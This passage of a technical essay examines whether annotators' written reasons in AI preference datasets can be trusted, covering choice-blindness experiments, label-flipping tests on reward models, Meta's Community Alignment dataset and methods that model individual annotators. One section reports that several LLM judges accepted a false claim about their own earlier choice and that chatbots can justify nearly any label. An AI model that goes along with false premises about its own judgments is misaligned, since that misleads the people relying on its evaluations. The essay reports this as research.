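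Asking for a reason could make an annotator's mistaken choice permanent. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people sometimes come to like a swapped-in option more after accepting it. An annotator who has defended the wrong response may therefore choose it again if the developer repeats the question.

### The effect on reward models

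To test how wrong labels affect reward models, Wu also flipped randomly chosen labels in the Anthropic dataset and trained on the result. This test did not use the workers' swaps, which changed only the page where workers explained the choices they had already made.

Flipping 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap required flipping 33%. Accuracy was much less sensitive to flipped labels. Flipping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss.

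Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps erased nearly all of what the models had learned, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Wu argues that people are most likely to miss swaps on close pairs, so choice blindness would do more damage than random noise.

That argument holds only if choice blindness changes the labels, which the human experiment did not test. The results show that a reward model can lose much of its signal while scoring well on accuracy. To find out whether made-up reasons harm a reward model, someone would have to train one on reasons for real choices and another on reasons for swapped ones.

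Replacing annotators with LLM judges may not solve the problem. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the response they had just rejected, and asked them to elaborate. Nine almost always corrected this false claim, but the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models could usually reread their earlier explanations, but when DeepSeek-R1 had given only a label at first, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

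### When a made-up reason is still useful

A stated reason can help predict an annotator's other choices even if it did not cause the choice it accompanies. Suppose an annotator picks A because it is on the right and then writes "B is too long". If that annotator later rejects long responses more often than other people do, the comment was still useful for predicting their choices.

Written reasons can help model disagreement only if they differ between annotators and add information beyond the annotators' past labels. Nisbett and Wilson give some grounds for doubt. In one experiment, most students who read a scene from the novel *Rabbit, Run* said that a description of a messy crib had increased its emotional impact. Students who had read the scene without the description predicted almost the same effect, yet both groups had found the scene equally moving. A reason that anyone could guess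 from the responses being compared reveals little about the annotator who wrote it.

The LiveNLI annotators differed a good deal in the kinds of reasons they gave. Researchers have tested more directly whether stated reasons explain choices, by comparing people's reasons with patterns in their choices and by using a person's reasons to predict their labels.

A developer can also check factual reasons, such as a complaint about a wrong year, regardless of why the annotator gave them. This works only if the reason makes a specific claim, and over a third of the reasons in Wu's swap trials were too vague to check.

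An annotator's stated reason may be factually correct but not explain their choice. One worker preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page swapped in the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The worker praised it for mentioning the brightness. Venus is that bright, so a fact-checker could have approved this reason even though it had nothing to do with the worker's original choice.

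People might also notice more swaps when a choice matters to them. This would make reasons in preference datasets more trustworthy only if annotators care enough about the responses they compare. In the study by Hall and colleagues, people with stronger opinions corrected more reversals, but their reversals were also larger (a 9 became a 1, while a 6 became a 4) and may have been easier to see. Even at the ends of the scale, participants missed 31% of the reversals. None of these experiments varied what people stood to gain or lose, and a crowdworker reading a stranger's conversation probably has less at stake than someone discussing their own politics.

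Wu suggests asking people to state their criteria before they choose. A developer could show annotators the prompt alone, ask what a good answer should do, and only then reveal the responses. Annotators couldn't be justifying a choice they hadn't yet made, although they might ignore their own criteria or notice something important only after reading the responses.

### Reasons written by a chatbot

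An annotator can also paste both responses into a chatbot and ask why one is better. The chatbot's answer may be detailed and accurate but unrelated to what the annotator thought. The language models in *EVADE* justified nearly every possible label, so a chatbot could probably produce a plausible reason for a random choice. Fact-checking the reason wouldn't expose this if the chatbot described the responses correctly.

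Wu disabled copying and pasting and rejected reasons that were too short or repetitive. Workers could still have retyped a chatbot's answer, so a chatbot may have written some of the 42 reasons that fitted the swapped-in response. The experiment also can't measure how many workers would have pasted a chatbot's answer if they had been able to.

A developer could estimate how often annotators use chatbots to write their reasons by recording when they paste text and how fast they type, or by asking a sample of them to explain their choices aloud. Rules meant to improve the reasons may encourage this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* required at least ten words per reason, which gives a hurried annotator a motive to use a chatbot. MicroTalk kept workers whose reasons scored as complex, a filter that a chatbot could easily help someone pass.

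## Community Alignment: reasons from many people on the same prompts

Written reasons are more useful when a developer can check them against other evidence, and Community Alignment, a public dataset from Meta, allows two such checks. If ten people judge the same responses, the developer can see whether people who chose differently also gave different reasons. If each of them also judges responses to dozens of other prompts, the developer can see whether someone who complains about long answers usually rejects them.

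Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, an annotator chose the best of four responses from a Llama model. Annotators wrote a reason for their choice in 44% of comparisons, or about 103,000.

At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The researchers prepared only 1,146 prompts in English and then had them translated, so the 2,582 presumably include each translation as a separate prompt. If so, people who judged the same prompt usually shared a language, which makes the dataset better suited to studying disagreement within countries than between them.

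PRISM, an earlier dataset whose annotators also talked to chatbots about their values, lacks this overlap.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Written feedback | Per conversation | Per comparison |

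One PRISM annotator wrote, "it was missing asking me questions, a conversation is a back and forth". The complaint is clear, but it is about the whole conversation and doesn't explain why the annotator preferred one response to another. Nobody else judged the same prompt, so a developer can't tell whether other people would have disagreed.

Community Alignment has both overlapping annotators and written reasons. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call it the first preference dataset with both, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* already had them, with fewer people per prompt. The difference in instructions is more important. NVIDIA gave the HelpSteer2 annotators a list of priorities, while Meta told its annotators to rely only on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. A complaint about length is therefore more likely to be the annotator's own opinion in Community Alignment than in HelpSteer2.

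Most of the prompts with ten or more annotators are about things like travel, writing and careers, where people's values may matter less. The researchers used a language model to draft the shared prompts and told it to avoid politics, health and civil rights, among other subjects. They encouraged annotators to bring up religion, family or politics in their own prompts, but only one person judged each of those prompts.

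Many dissenting labels also have no written reason. Suppose seven people choose one response and three choose another, and each has a 44% chance of explaining their choice. The three dissenters would write 1.3 reasons in total on average, and 18% of the time they would write none.

### How the researchers audited the reasons

Annotators started with ten training conversations, in which they had to justify every choice. About 9% of the training tasks were attention tests with only one relevant response. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, for example, the other responses might be a recipe, a joke and something about booking a cruise. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests.

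Auditors then read a random sample of over 1,000 conversations and rated the reasons as high, medium or low quality. Annotators worked in groups of 500 from the same country, and a group could not start the main task until at least 85% of its reasons were rated medium or high.

In the main task, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices. The share of choices with explanations is higher in the whole dataset, probably because the dataset includes the training conversations. The researchers removed annotators who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted in text or seemed to be using AI tools. In all, they removed more than 350 people for failing quality or performance checks.

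The auditors looked for reasons that explained the choice in detail. A reason could meet that standard and still be inaccurate or made up after the choice.

Annotators also had to write their reasons in English so that the auditors could read them. An Italian annotator read the prompt and responses in Italian, then explained the choice in English, probably a second language. A vague reason from such an annotator may reflect limited English rather than carelessness. The rule also gives honest annotators a motive to translate their thoughts with an AI tool, which an auditor could mistake for cheating.

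### When every response shares the same values

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One annotator wants a reply that mentions faith, and another wants a secular one. If all four responses are secular, both annotators may choose the same one and write that it is kind. Neither their labels nor their reasons would show that they wanted different replies.

Most people asked to explain a choice will talk about the options they were given, though an annotator could write that something was missing. In a pilot study with about 200 people per country, the researchers invited participants to describe a better response when none of the options suited them. These descriptions can reveal a value that all the options leave out.

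To find out how much variety chatbots offer, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose among four responses to each. The survey focused on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the second from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

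For each prompt, the researchers picked four responses: one from each end of a dimension, a balanced one between them, and Llama's default answer. They scored each choice among the first three as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the results. They then used GPT-4o, which had matched their own labels 80–91% of the time, to score 21 language models' answers to the same prompts.

People in every country varied widely, but in English nearly all the models scored as secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each dimension. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any of the models.

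This calculation leaves out every choice of Llama's default answer. Americans chose that answer 61% of the time, and people in India, where it was least popular, chose it 35% of the time. The researchers excluded it because it usually leaned secular or self-expressive, which gave that side two of the four options. But someone who scores as traditional may have been happy with the default answer on most prompts.

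Leaving it out also means each person's score is based on very few choices. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two dimensions, so a participant saw roughly seven on each. Without the default choices, an American has about three left per dimension. If everyone had picked at random among the other three responses, 37% of people would still have scored above the midpoint and 37% below it. So some of the variation between people is probably noise, and we can't tell from the survey how much comes from lasting differences in values.

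The evidence that models offer too little variety is stronger. When the researchers drew four separate answers from a model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. If a traditional answer were equally likely on every prompt, the 15% figure would mean that about 4% of answers were traditional, and a developer would need 17 draws for an even chance of getting one.

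Asking a model for variety is more efficient than drawing more answers from it. When the researchers told one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose to 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They used it to create the responses in Community Alignment, along with one default answer in the first turn of each conversation.

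### What diverse responses made it possible to learn

The researchers tested the method on prompts from PRISM with three sets of responses: repeated draws from a single Llama model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and responses from a Llama model asked for diverse values. GPT-4o acted as an annotator who always chose the response closest to a given value. The researchers trained new models on these choices and had GPT-4o judge whether the new models' answers expressed the value better than the original model's. A score of 50% means training made no difference.

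These are the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with DPO:

| Value to learn | Repeated draws | 21 models | Asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Responses from 21 models did little better than repeated samples from one model. When four responses expressed the same values, GPT-4o could not choose between them on that basis and the researchers broke the tie at random, so the label was useless for training the new model.

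Diverse responses did not help in every case, contrary to the paper's claim. When the researchers gave the same Llama model ten example choices in its prompt instead of training it, it scored 43% on survival values with diverse responses and 49% with responses from the 21 models.

GPT-4o also applied a single value to every prompt, which real people don't do. The experiment shows that a model can't learn a preference if the responses don't differ in ways that reveal it, but it didn't test how well a model would learn the mixed preferences of 3,603 people.

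### Finding what people prefer without reading their reasons

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to describe what a model can learn from a preference dataset. They applied it to seven datasets, including the English part of Community Alignment, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

The method starts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For each pair of responses, the researchers subtract one embedding from the other. The result captures how the responses differ, but in numbers that people can't interpret.

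A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild each difference from 32 features, using only about four for each one. This limit encourages features that each represent one recognisable contrast, such as lists versus paragraphs. A feature is positive if response A has more of it and negative if response B does.

Next, a language model reads five pairs on which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it. A second language model uses the description to judge which response in each of 300 other pairs has more of the feature. The researchers keep the description only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's actual values.

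Finally, a regression estimates how each feature relates to people's choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)}}$$

Here *z* is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in length and α is a constant. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward gap split into human-readable parts. If β is positive, people tend to choose the response with more of the feature, after controlling for length.

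On Community Alignment, the features predicted choices with an AUROC of 0.687, compared with 0.769 for an ordinary reward model. Annotators preferred lists to paragraphs by a wide margin. A response's predicted win rate was 48 percentage points lower when it used paragraphs and the other response used lists than in the reverse case.

The features also show how the choice of responses limits the disagreements a dataset can record. PRISM's responses, which came from 21 models, differ mostly in style, tone and whether the chatbot refuses to answer. Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

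However, asking for diverse values can produce odd responses. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. One user asked what to wear to a formal event, and the rejected response suggested renting or thrift shopping to protect the environment. Another wanted to build a website, and the response suggested choosing a web host that runs on renewable energy.

Movva and colleagues argue that people rejected these responses because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. They note that 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But the first version of the paper (2025) reports that the effect varied significantly with annotators' politics and country, so values may also have contributed.

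Written reasons could help distinguish annotators who give the same label for different reasons. An annotator who writes "I only asked what to wear" is objecting to an irrelevant answer, while one who writes "I'm tired of climate lectures" is expressing a value.

### Comparing the features with the reasons

The method never uses the annotators' written reasons, so Movva and colleagues used them as a check. For 5,000 random pairs, they asked GPT-5 whether the annotator's reason mentioned any of the four features on which the responses differed most. GPT-5 found a mention in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when they substituted four random features that were not active for that pair.

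The second figure is high partly because some features are very general. A comment that a response was practical will match "directly answers with concrete, practical suggestions" on many prompts. Correcting for chance, as in Cohen's kappa, gives (0.604 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or about 0.41.

This is good evidence that many annotators described real differences between the responses. It is weaker evidence that those differences explain their choices, because the researchers told GPT-5 to ignore the direction of the preference. "I love the list" and "I hate the list" would both match a feature about lists. A reason invented after the fact, like those in the swapped-choice experiments, might also match if it mentioned a real difference.

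The other 40% of reasons may still be good. Annotators chose among four responses but the features describe only two, so a reason may refer to one of the other two. A reason may also concern something the features can't capture, such as a factual mistake, since embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct.

GPT-5 was also told to reject loose matches. One annotator gave a clear reason for preferring a plot outline, saying it was "the most structured". The strongest feature was about time management, and GPT-5 found no match between the two, even though the outline was structured by the number of minutes in each part.

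Unusual values could also end up among the unmatched reasons. The network has only 32 features for the whole dataset, so they have to cover common contrasts. If one annotator in 200 cares whether a response respects a religious dietary rule, there will probably be no feature for it. A developer who treated unmatched reasons as noise could delete the views that the reasons were supposed to preserve. Someone would have to read a sample of the unmatched reasons to find out how many are vague, mistaken or rare.

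### Separate weights for each annotator

Movva and colleagues also looked for features that divide annotators. They gave each annotator their own β for a feature, instead of using one for everyone, and assumed that these values follow a normal distribution. A wider distribution means that annotators differ more on that feature.

Annotators disagreed most, by far, about whether a response should use paragraphs instead of lists. The average weight on paragraphs was −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42, so the dataset as a whole strongly favours lists, but an estimated 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

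The same calculation suggests that a minority of annotators go against the average preference on more value-laden features. Sustainability had an average weight of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so about 10% of annotators would like it. About 11% would prefer cultural or spiritual reflections to practical details. These estimates are rough and depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

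The researchers tested whether individual weights improve predictions. They fitted a shared model to the less active half of the annotators. For each of the more active annotators, they used up to 16 of that person's conversations to adjust the weight on paragraphs and lists, then predicted the person's other choices. With 16 conversations, AUROC improved by up to 1.1%.

The gain is small partly because few comparisons depend on this feature. It appears in 16% of pairs, so if 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, the shared model adjusts its prediction in the wrong direction on only about 3% of comparisons. The people who prefer paragraphs may have benefited much more than the average, but the researchers don't report their results separately.

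They deliberately adjusted only a matter of style. A model that adapted to people's politics might predict their choices better, but it could also trap them in echo chambers. A developer who wants to represent minority values can't avoid that risk by personalising only the format.

### Using the reasons themselves

Neither paper trains a reward model on the written reasons or uses them to sort disagreements by cause. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that reasons attached to individual comparisons could be useful in training, and point to earlier work that added explanations to DPO. Movva and colleagues trained reward models on the labels alone. Their best model with 3 billion parameters correctly predicted 68.6% of unseen choices, and their best with 8 billion predicted 68.7%, so increasing the model's size did not make up for the lack of information about the annotators.

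The first version of Movva and colleagues' paper quotes several of the reasons. They come from different prompts, so none can be paired with a reason for the opposite choice, but they show roughly what sorting the reasons would involve.

| Subject | What the annotator wrote | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| A cycling route | "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned" | Taste in format |
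| Nightlife | "I love the idea of an alternative lifestyle in the bohemian quarter" | Taste, or perhaps values |
| Language skills needed for a job | "Response C is being too strict" | Hidden context, if the annotator pictured a junior job |
| Design software | "it makes the information clear that Sketch is designed specifically for iOS" | A misreading or slip, since the response said macOS |

The comment about Sketch shows why sorting requires more than a fact-check. The annotator got the operating system wrong but may still have preferred the response because it explained clearly where the program runs. A second round like VariErr's would not settle this, because annotators there could only accept or reject an explanation as written. If this annotator rejected their own comment because it named the wrong operating system, a sound label could be counted as an error. A developer would have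 to decide whether the mistake affected the choice, or check what the same person said about clarity in other conversations.

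## Models of individual annotators' labels and reasons

Looking up what an annotator said about other items helps only if that person's reasons are consistent across items. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* tests for this consistency on VariErr and on a second dataset, in which people scored pairs of Quora questions from −5 (definitely not paraphrases) to 5 (definitely paraphrases). Each dataset has four annotators, who wrote nearly 500 explanations apiece.

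The annotators used the labels differently. In VariErr, kappa between pairs of annotators was only 0.31 to 0.41. In the paraphrase dataset, one annotator gave low scores to 59% of the question pairs and another gave high scores to 79%. A model can learn tendencies like these from labels alone, so the researchers also looked for personal patterns in the explanations.

### Shuffling names within an item

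They measured 20 features of each explanation, including its length, its use of modal verbs (such as "could" and "might"), first-person words and quotation marks, and how many of the item's words it repeated. The averages differed between annotators, but the averages of any four people would differ a little by chance.

To find out how much, the researchers used a within-item permutation test, which randomly reassigns the annotators' names among each item's explanations. For example, if four people explain an item in 5, 9, 14 and 20 words, the item keeps those four explanations, but the 20-word one may now be attributed to someone else. Shuffling removes patterns such as one annotator usually writing the longest explanation, while the mix of subjects and labels stays the same.

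The annotator's identity accounted for 3.9% of the variation in the average VariErr feature, compared with 0.6% after shuffling. In the paraphrase dataset, the figures were 12.9% and 0.7%. The reported p-value of 0.0002 is the smallest that 5,000 shuffles can produce, so presumably no shuffle matched the real figures. The annotators do have habits, but a single VariErr explanation gives very little information about those habits.

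### Subtracting the item

The researchers then trained a classifier to name the annotator from an embedding of the annotation, meaning the label and its explanation together. Annotations of the same item tend to have similar embeddings whoever wrote them, because they discuss the same things. The researchers therefore calculated a residual embedding. If *i* is the embedding of the item and *e* is the embedding of the annotation, both scaled to length 1, the residual is what remains of *e* after subtracting the part that points in the same direction as *i*:

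$$r = \frac{e - (e \cdot i)\,i}{\lVert e - (e \cdot i)\,i \rVert}$$

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the item's is (1, 0), and two annotators' are (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28). The annotators' embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means identical directions. Subtracting (0.96, 0) from each and rescaling gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

Real residuals still contain some information about the item. A regression on them could recover 4.5% of the variation in the VariErr item embeddings, down from 18% before the subtraction.

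The researchers trained the classifier on half of the items and tested it on the other half. They gave it either one annotation or the average of several by the same person. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| VariErr annotations averaged | Item and annotation together | Annotation alone | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 54.7% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 78.0% | 78.8% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
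| 50 | 83.9% | 97.0% | 96.4% |

Averaging helped the classifier far more than the subtraction did. Over fifty annotations, the subjects of the items largely cancel out and the annotator's habits add up, so the classifier did just as well without the residual. The paraphrase annotators were easier to recognise. The classifier identified them from one residual 87.8% of the time, and from the average of ten every time.

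The labels also helped the classifier, since someone who chooses neutral unusually often will stand out over fifty annotations even if their explanations are ordinary. The researchers drew their groups of fifty from only about 230 test annotations per person, so the groups overlap heavily and the 96.4% is less certain than it looks.

Even a trivial writing habit can identify an annotator over many examples. Suppose one annotator uses "might" in 30% of explanations and another uses it in 15%. If we guessed which of them wrote a single explanation by checking for "might", we would be right 57.5% of the time. If we had fifty explanations by the same person and counted how many contained the word, we would be right about 90% of the time.

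### Preferring one valid answer to another

The researchers next tried to train language models to predict a particular annotator's label and explanation. They started with two small open models, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The simplest methods prompted the model with 50 of the annotator's past answers, a written profile based on those answers, or both. Fine-tuning instead trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each annotator's 250 to 300 training annotations.

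Their own method, cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO), continues training from the fine-tuned model. It pairs the target annotator's answer to an item, z⁺, with another annotator's answer to the same item, z⁻, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(z^+) - s(z^-)\,]\big), \qquad s(z) = \log\frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives answer *z* to item *x*, π_ref is the same probability under the fine-tuned model that training started from, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. This is the DPO loss, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model with βs(z) as the reward. DPO normally teaches a model that one answer is better than another, but CAPO treats both answers as valid and teaches the model only that z⁺ is more typical of this annotator.

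At the start of training, both scores are zero and the loss is 0.693. If the model doubles the probability of the target's answer and halves the probability of the other answer, the scores differ by 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.626.

The researchers paired only answers with the same label for VariErr, but allowed scores to differ by one point for the paraphrase dataset. The model therefore learns mainly how the target annotator explains a label, and little about which label that person would choose.

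### Recognisable answers and accurate ones

The table shows the results on VariErr. Label accuracy is the share of the annotator's labels that the model matched. To measure recognisability, a classifier trained on the human annotations was given the model's answers in groups of 20. Recognisability is the average probability that the classifier assigned to the annotator being modelled.

| Method | Qwen3 label accuracy | Qwen3 recognisability | Llama 3.2 label accuracy | Llama 3.2 recognisability |
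|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's number only | 47.2% | 0.24 | 31.5% | 0.26 |
| 50 examples in the prompt | 53.5% | 0.34 | 38.0% | 0.30 |
| Profile and 50 examples | 54.5% | 0.49 | 41.2% | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuning, one shared adapter | 63.2% | 0.31 | 57.5% | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuning, separate adapters | 63.8% | 0.85 | 51.2% | 0.91 |
| CAPO | 62.7% | 0.87 | 51.2% | 0.92 |

Separate adapters made the models far more recognisable than prompting did, and CAPO made them slightly more recognisable still. But CAPO did not improve label accuracy on VariErr. About 52% of VariErr annotations are neutral, so a model that always predicted "neutral" would probably have matched the annotators' labels about as often as the Llama model trained with CAPO.

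The shared adapter was trained on all four annotators at once, with only a number to indicate which one to imitate. Its answers were barely recognisable as any particular annotator's, yet it predicted individual labels about as well as the separate adapters with Qwen3 and six points better with Llama. The benefit of training on four times as many examples may have outweighed the harm of blending the annotators together.

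Two other results also show that higher recognisability does not guarantee higher label accuracy. When the researchers let CAPO pair answers with different labels, Qwen3's recognisability rose to 0.92 but its label accuracy fell to 57.5%. A much larger Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, given only a profile and 50 examples, matched 65.5% of labels with a recognisability of 0.54. A developer who needs to predict an annotator's choices should therefore measure label accuracy directly.

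CAPO did somewhat better on the paraphrase dataset. With CAPO, Qwen3 matched 45.5% of scores exactly, compared with 45.0% after ordinary fine-tuning with separate adapters and 41.5% with a profile and examples. With Llama, separate adapters matched 45.0% and the shared adapter 38.5%. The paraphrase annotators used the scale very differently, so sharing an adapter probably reduced accuracy more here.

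Two people also read explanations for 50 VariErr items and marked which made sense for the annotator the model was imitating. The researchers emphasise that both readers accepted CAPO's explanations most often, followed by fine-tuning's and then prompting's. One reader accepted 45.5% of CAPO's explanations and 27% of prompting's. The other showed no real preference, accepting 92 of 200 from CAPO, 91 from fine-tuning and 90 from prompting.

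### The 2025 shared task

Other researchers have tried to predict the same annotators' labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the Learning With Disagreements shared task, a competition with one track for predicting each annotator's label. The competition used VariErr's first-round labels, the paraphrase dataset, and two larger datasets in which people judged irony and sarcasm.

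| Dataset | Annotators | Written explanations | Best error | Error when always predicting the most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr | 4 | Yes | 0.124 | 0.345 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | Yes | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | No | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 506 | No | 0.289 | 0.316 |

For VariErr and irony, the error is the share of yes-or-no labels that the system got wrong, with each of VariErr's three labels counted separately. For the other two datasets, it is the average distance between the system's score and the annotator's, as a share of the scale.

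The best systems cut the error by 64% on VariErr and 78% on the paraphrase dataset, but by only 35% on sarcasm and 9% on irony. The three best teams on the first two datasets all used explanations, which Leonardelli and colleagues say improved the results. However, those two datasets also have nearly 500 annotations per person, compared with about 190 for irony and 37 for sarcasm.

Leonardelli and colleagues don't specify whether a system could read an annotator's explanation of a label when predicting that label. If it could, an explanation like "the premise doesn't say" would nearly reveal the label "neutral". A reward model wouldn't have such an explanation, because it has to predict a choice before anyone has explained it.

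The team that came first overall found that showing a model examples of the annotator's earlier labels produced large gains, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), by the second-place team, suggests that choosing those examples by label helps, although the comparison was inconclusive. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show how well any system predicts a new annotator's labels.

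### Learning to explain alongside the label

Learning to write explanations might also make a model better at predicting labels, if explanations contain information that labels don't. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) report a very large gain of this kind in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, using the shared task's version of VariErr.

They begin with a classifier that predicts which labels an annotator chose. Its inputs are a representation of the premise and hypothesis, a list of numbers learned for that annotator, and the annotator's age, gender, nationality and education. They then add one of two explainers, both built on Flan-T5, a small language model from Google.

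The post-hoc explainer takes only text as input. During training, its prompt contains the item, a description of the annotator and the annotator's actual labels. When the model is in use, the classifier's predicted probabilities replace those labels. The prefixed bridge explainer is connected more closely to the classifier through a small neural network, which converts the classifier's internal representation into extra inputs for Flan-T5. These inputs come before the words of the prompt and give the explainer information about the annotator that never appears as text.

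| Model | Macro-F1 | Exact match with the annotator's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier without explanations | 70.5 | Not given |
| Post-hoc explainer | 92.3 | 92.2% |
| Prefixed bridge explainer | 93.9 | 92.4% |

Macro-F1 averages a model's performance on the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Sarumi and colleagues conclude that learning to explain substantially improves label prediction.

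The design makes this hard to believe. Learning to explain can't have improved the classifier, because the classifier's weights stay fixed while the bridge explainer trains, and the post-hoc explainer has no connection through which training could change them. If the labels instead come from the explainers' output, the paper doesn't describe how.

The 70.5 comes from an earlier paper by the same group, so differences in training or scoring could also explain the gap. That earlier system's error on VariErr in the shared task was 0.345, the same as always predicting the most frequent label. An exact match of 92.4% would mean an error of at most 0.076, well below the winning system's 0.124. Such a high score would also be surprising because the labels include many mistakes. VariErr's annotators later rejected 11% of their own explanations. The test set has only 50 items, and Sarumi and colleagues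 did not run significance tests.

One published example suggests that an explanation can support a different label from the predicted one. According to the post-hoc explanation, the premise credited information technology, not the financial sector, which supports contradiction. But the explanation also included the classifier's probabilities, and the highest was for neutral if they are listed in the order used elsewhere in the paper.

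A fair test would train the same classifier twice, with and without the explanations, and let the explanation loss change its weights.

### Compressing past answers into a profile

A model could also predict an annotator's ratings from a short description of what they care about. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's past ratings and describe the values behind them. One profile for a toxicity task included "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model then read the profile and predicted the person's other ratings. The researchers trained the second model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

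They measured how much of the useful information in the ratings survived in the profile:

$$\text{share preserved} = \frac{L_{\text{nothing}} - L_{\text{profile}}}{L_{\text{nothing}} - L_{\text{ratings}}}$$

The *L* terms are the second model's average losses with no information about the person, with the profile, and with the past ratings themselves. If these losses were 1.00, 0.93 and 0.90, the profile would preserve 70% of the reduction in loss that the past ratings provide.

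Profiles preserved more than 70% of the information on all four large datasets, which covered opinion polls, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. In the moral judgments dataset, Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty as a separate annotator, so the "raters" are not people. Profiles predicted ratings better than demographics did on every dataset that had both, except the opinion polls, where political affiliation was highly predictive. The results for chatbot preferences are less certain, because that dataset had only about 8,000 ratings.

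On the toxicity task, sorting people into two groups by profile preserved 60% of the information. The two groups differed mainly in how easily they took offence. When the researchers sorted people into four groups instead, each demographic was spread almost evenly across them.

The profiles come from ratings alone, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that different values could fit the same ratings. Someone who rates insults as harmless may believe strongly in free speech, or may be used to rough humour. A written reason could show which explanation is right, so adding reasons to the ratings is an obvious next experiment.

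A profile can also be too general to help. In the CAPO experiments, the small Llama model wrote that one VariErr annotator chooses contradiction "when the context and statement have opposing meanings", which is practically the definition of the label. With Qwen3, a profile alone raised label accuracy only from 47.2% to 49.2%.

Because profiles are in plain language, people could read and correct their own. Asking people whether their profile is accurate would be a weak check, since participants in the swapped-choice experiments often defended opinions they had just rejected. A developer could instead mix each person's profile with several strangers' profiles and see whether that person can pick out their own.

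### What would show that a model had learned someone's values

Many of the stable features in the CAPO study are writing habits, such as using long sentences full of "could" and "maybe". These habits make an annotator easy to recognise but are of no use to a reward model.

The habits on the researchers' list don't fully explain the pattern, though. After the researchers removed from the residual embeddings everything a linear regression could predict from the 20 features, a classifier still identified the right VariErr annotator for 98% of groups of 20. What remained could include the annotators' reasoning, but also their favourite phrases and how often they chose each label. The researchers don't treat recognisability as a pure measure of reasoning style.

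Some of the differences are in how annotators decide. In the paraphrase dataset, one annotator asked whether two questions would have the same answer, and another mostly checked whether they were about the same topic. These standards can produce different scores for the same pair, but they are not values. Someone who chooses neutral because the premise leaves something out is applying a rule of evidence, and may have the same politics, tastes and morals as someone who chooses entailment.

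A model can also learn an annotator's general approach without learning their reason for a particular label. In one VariErr item, the premise is "I guess history repeats itself, Jane", and the hypothesis is that the speaker truly thinks the prior situation shows that history repeats itself. The annotator objected that the premise doesn't specify what shows this. The model trained with CAPO objected that the premise doesn't mention what the speaker truly thinks. The researchers present this as a success because both explanations point to missing information. But the missing information is different in each, so the model imitated the annotator's habit of looking for gaps without identifying the gap this annotator objected to.

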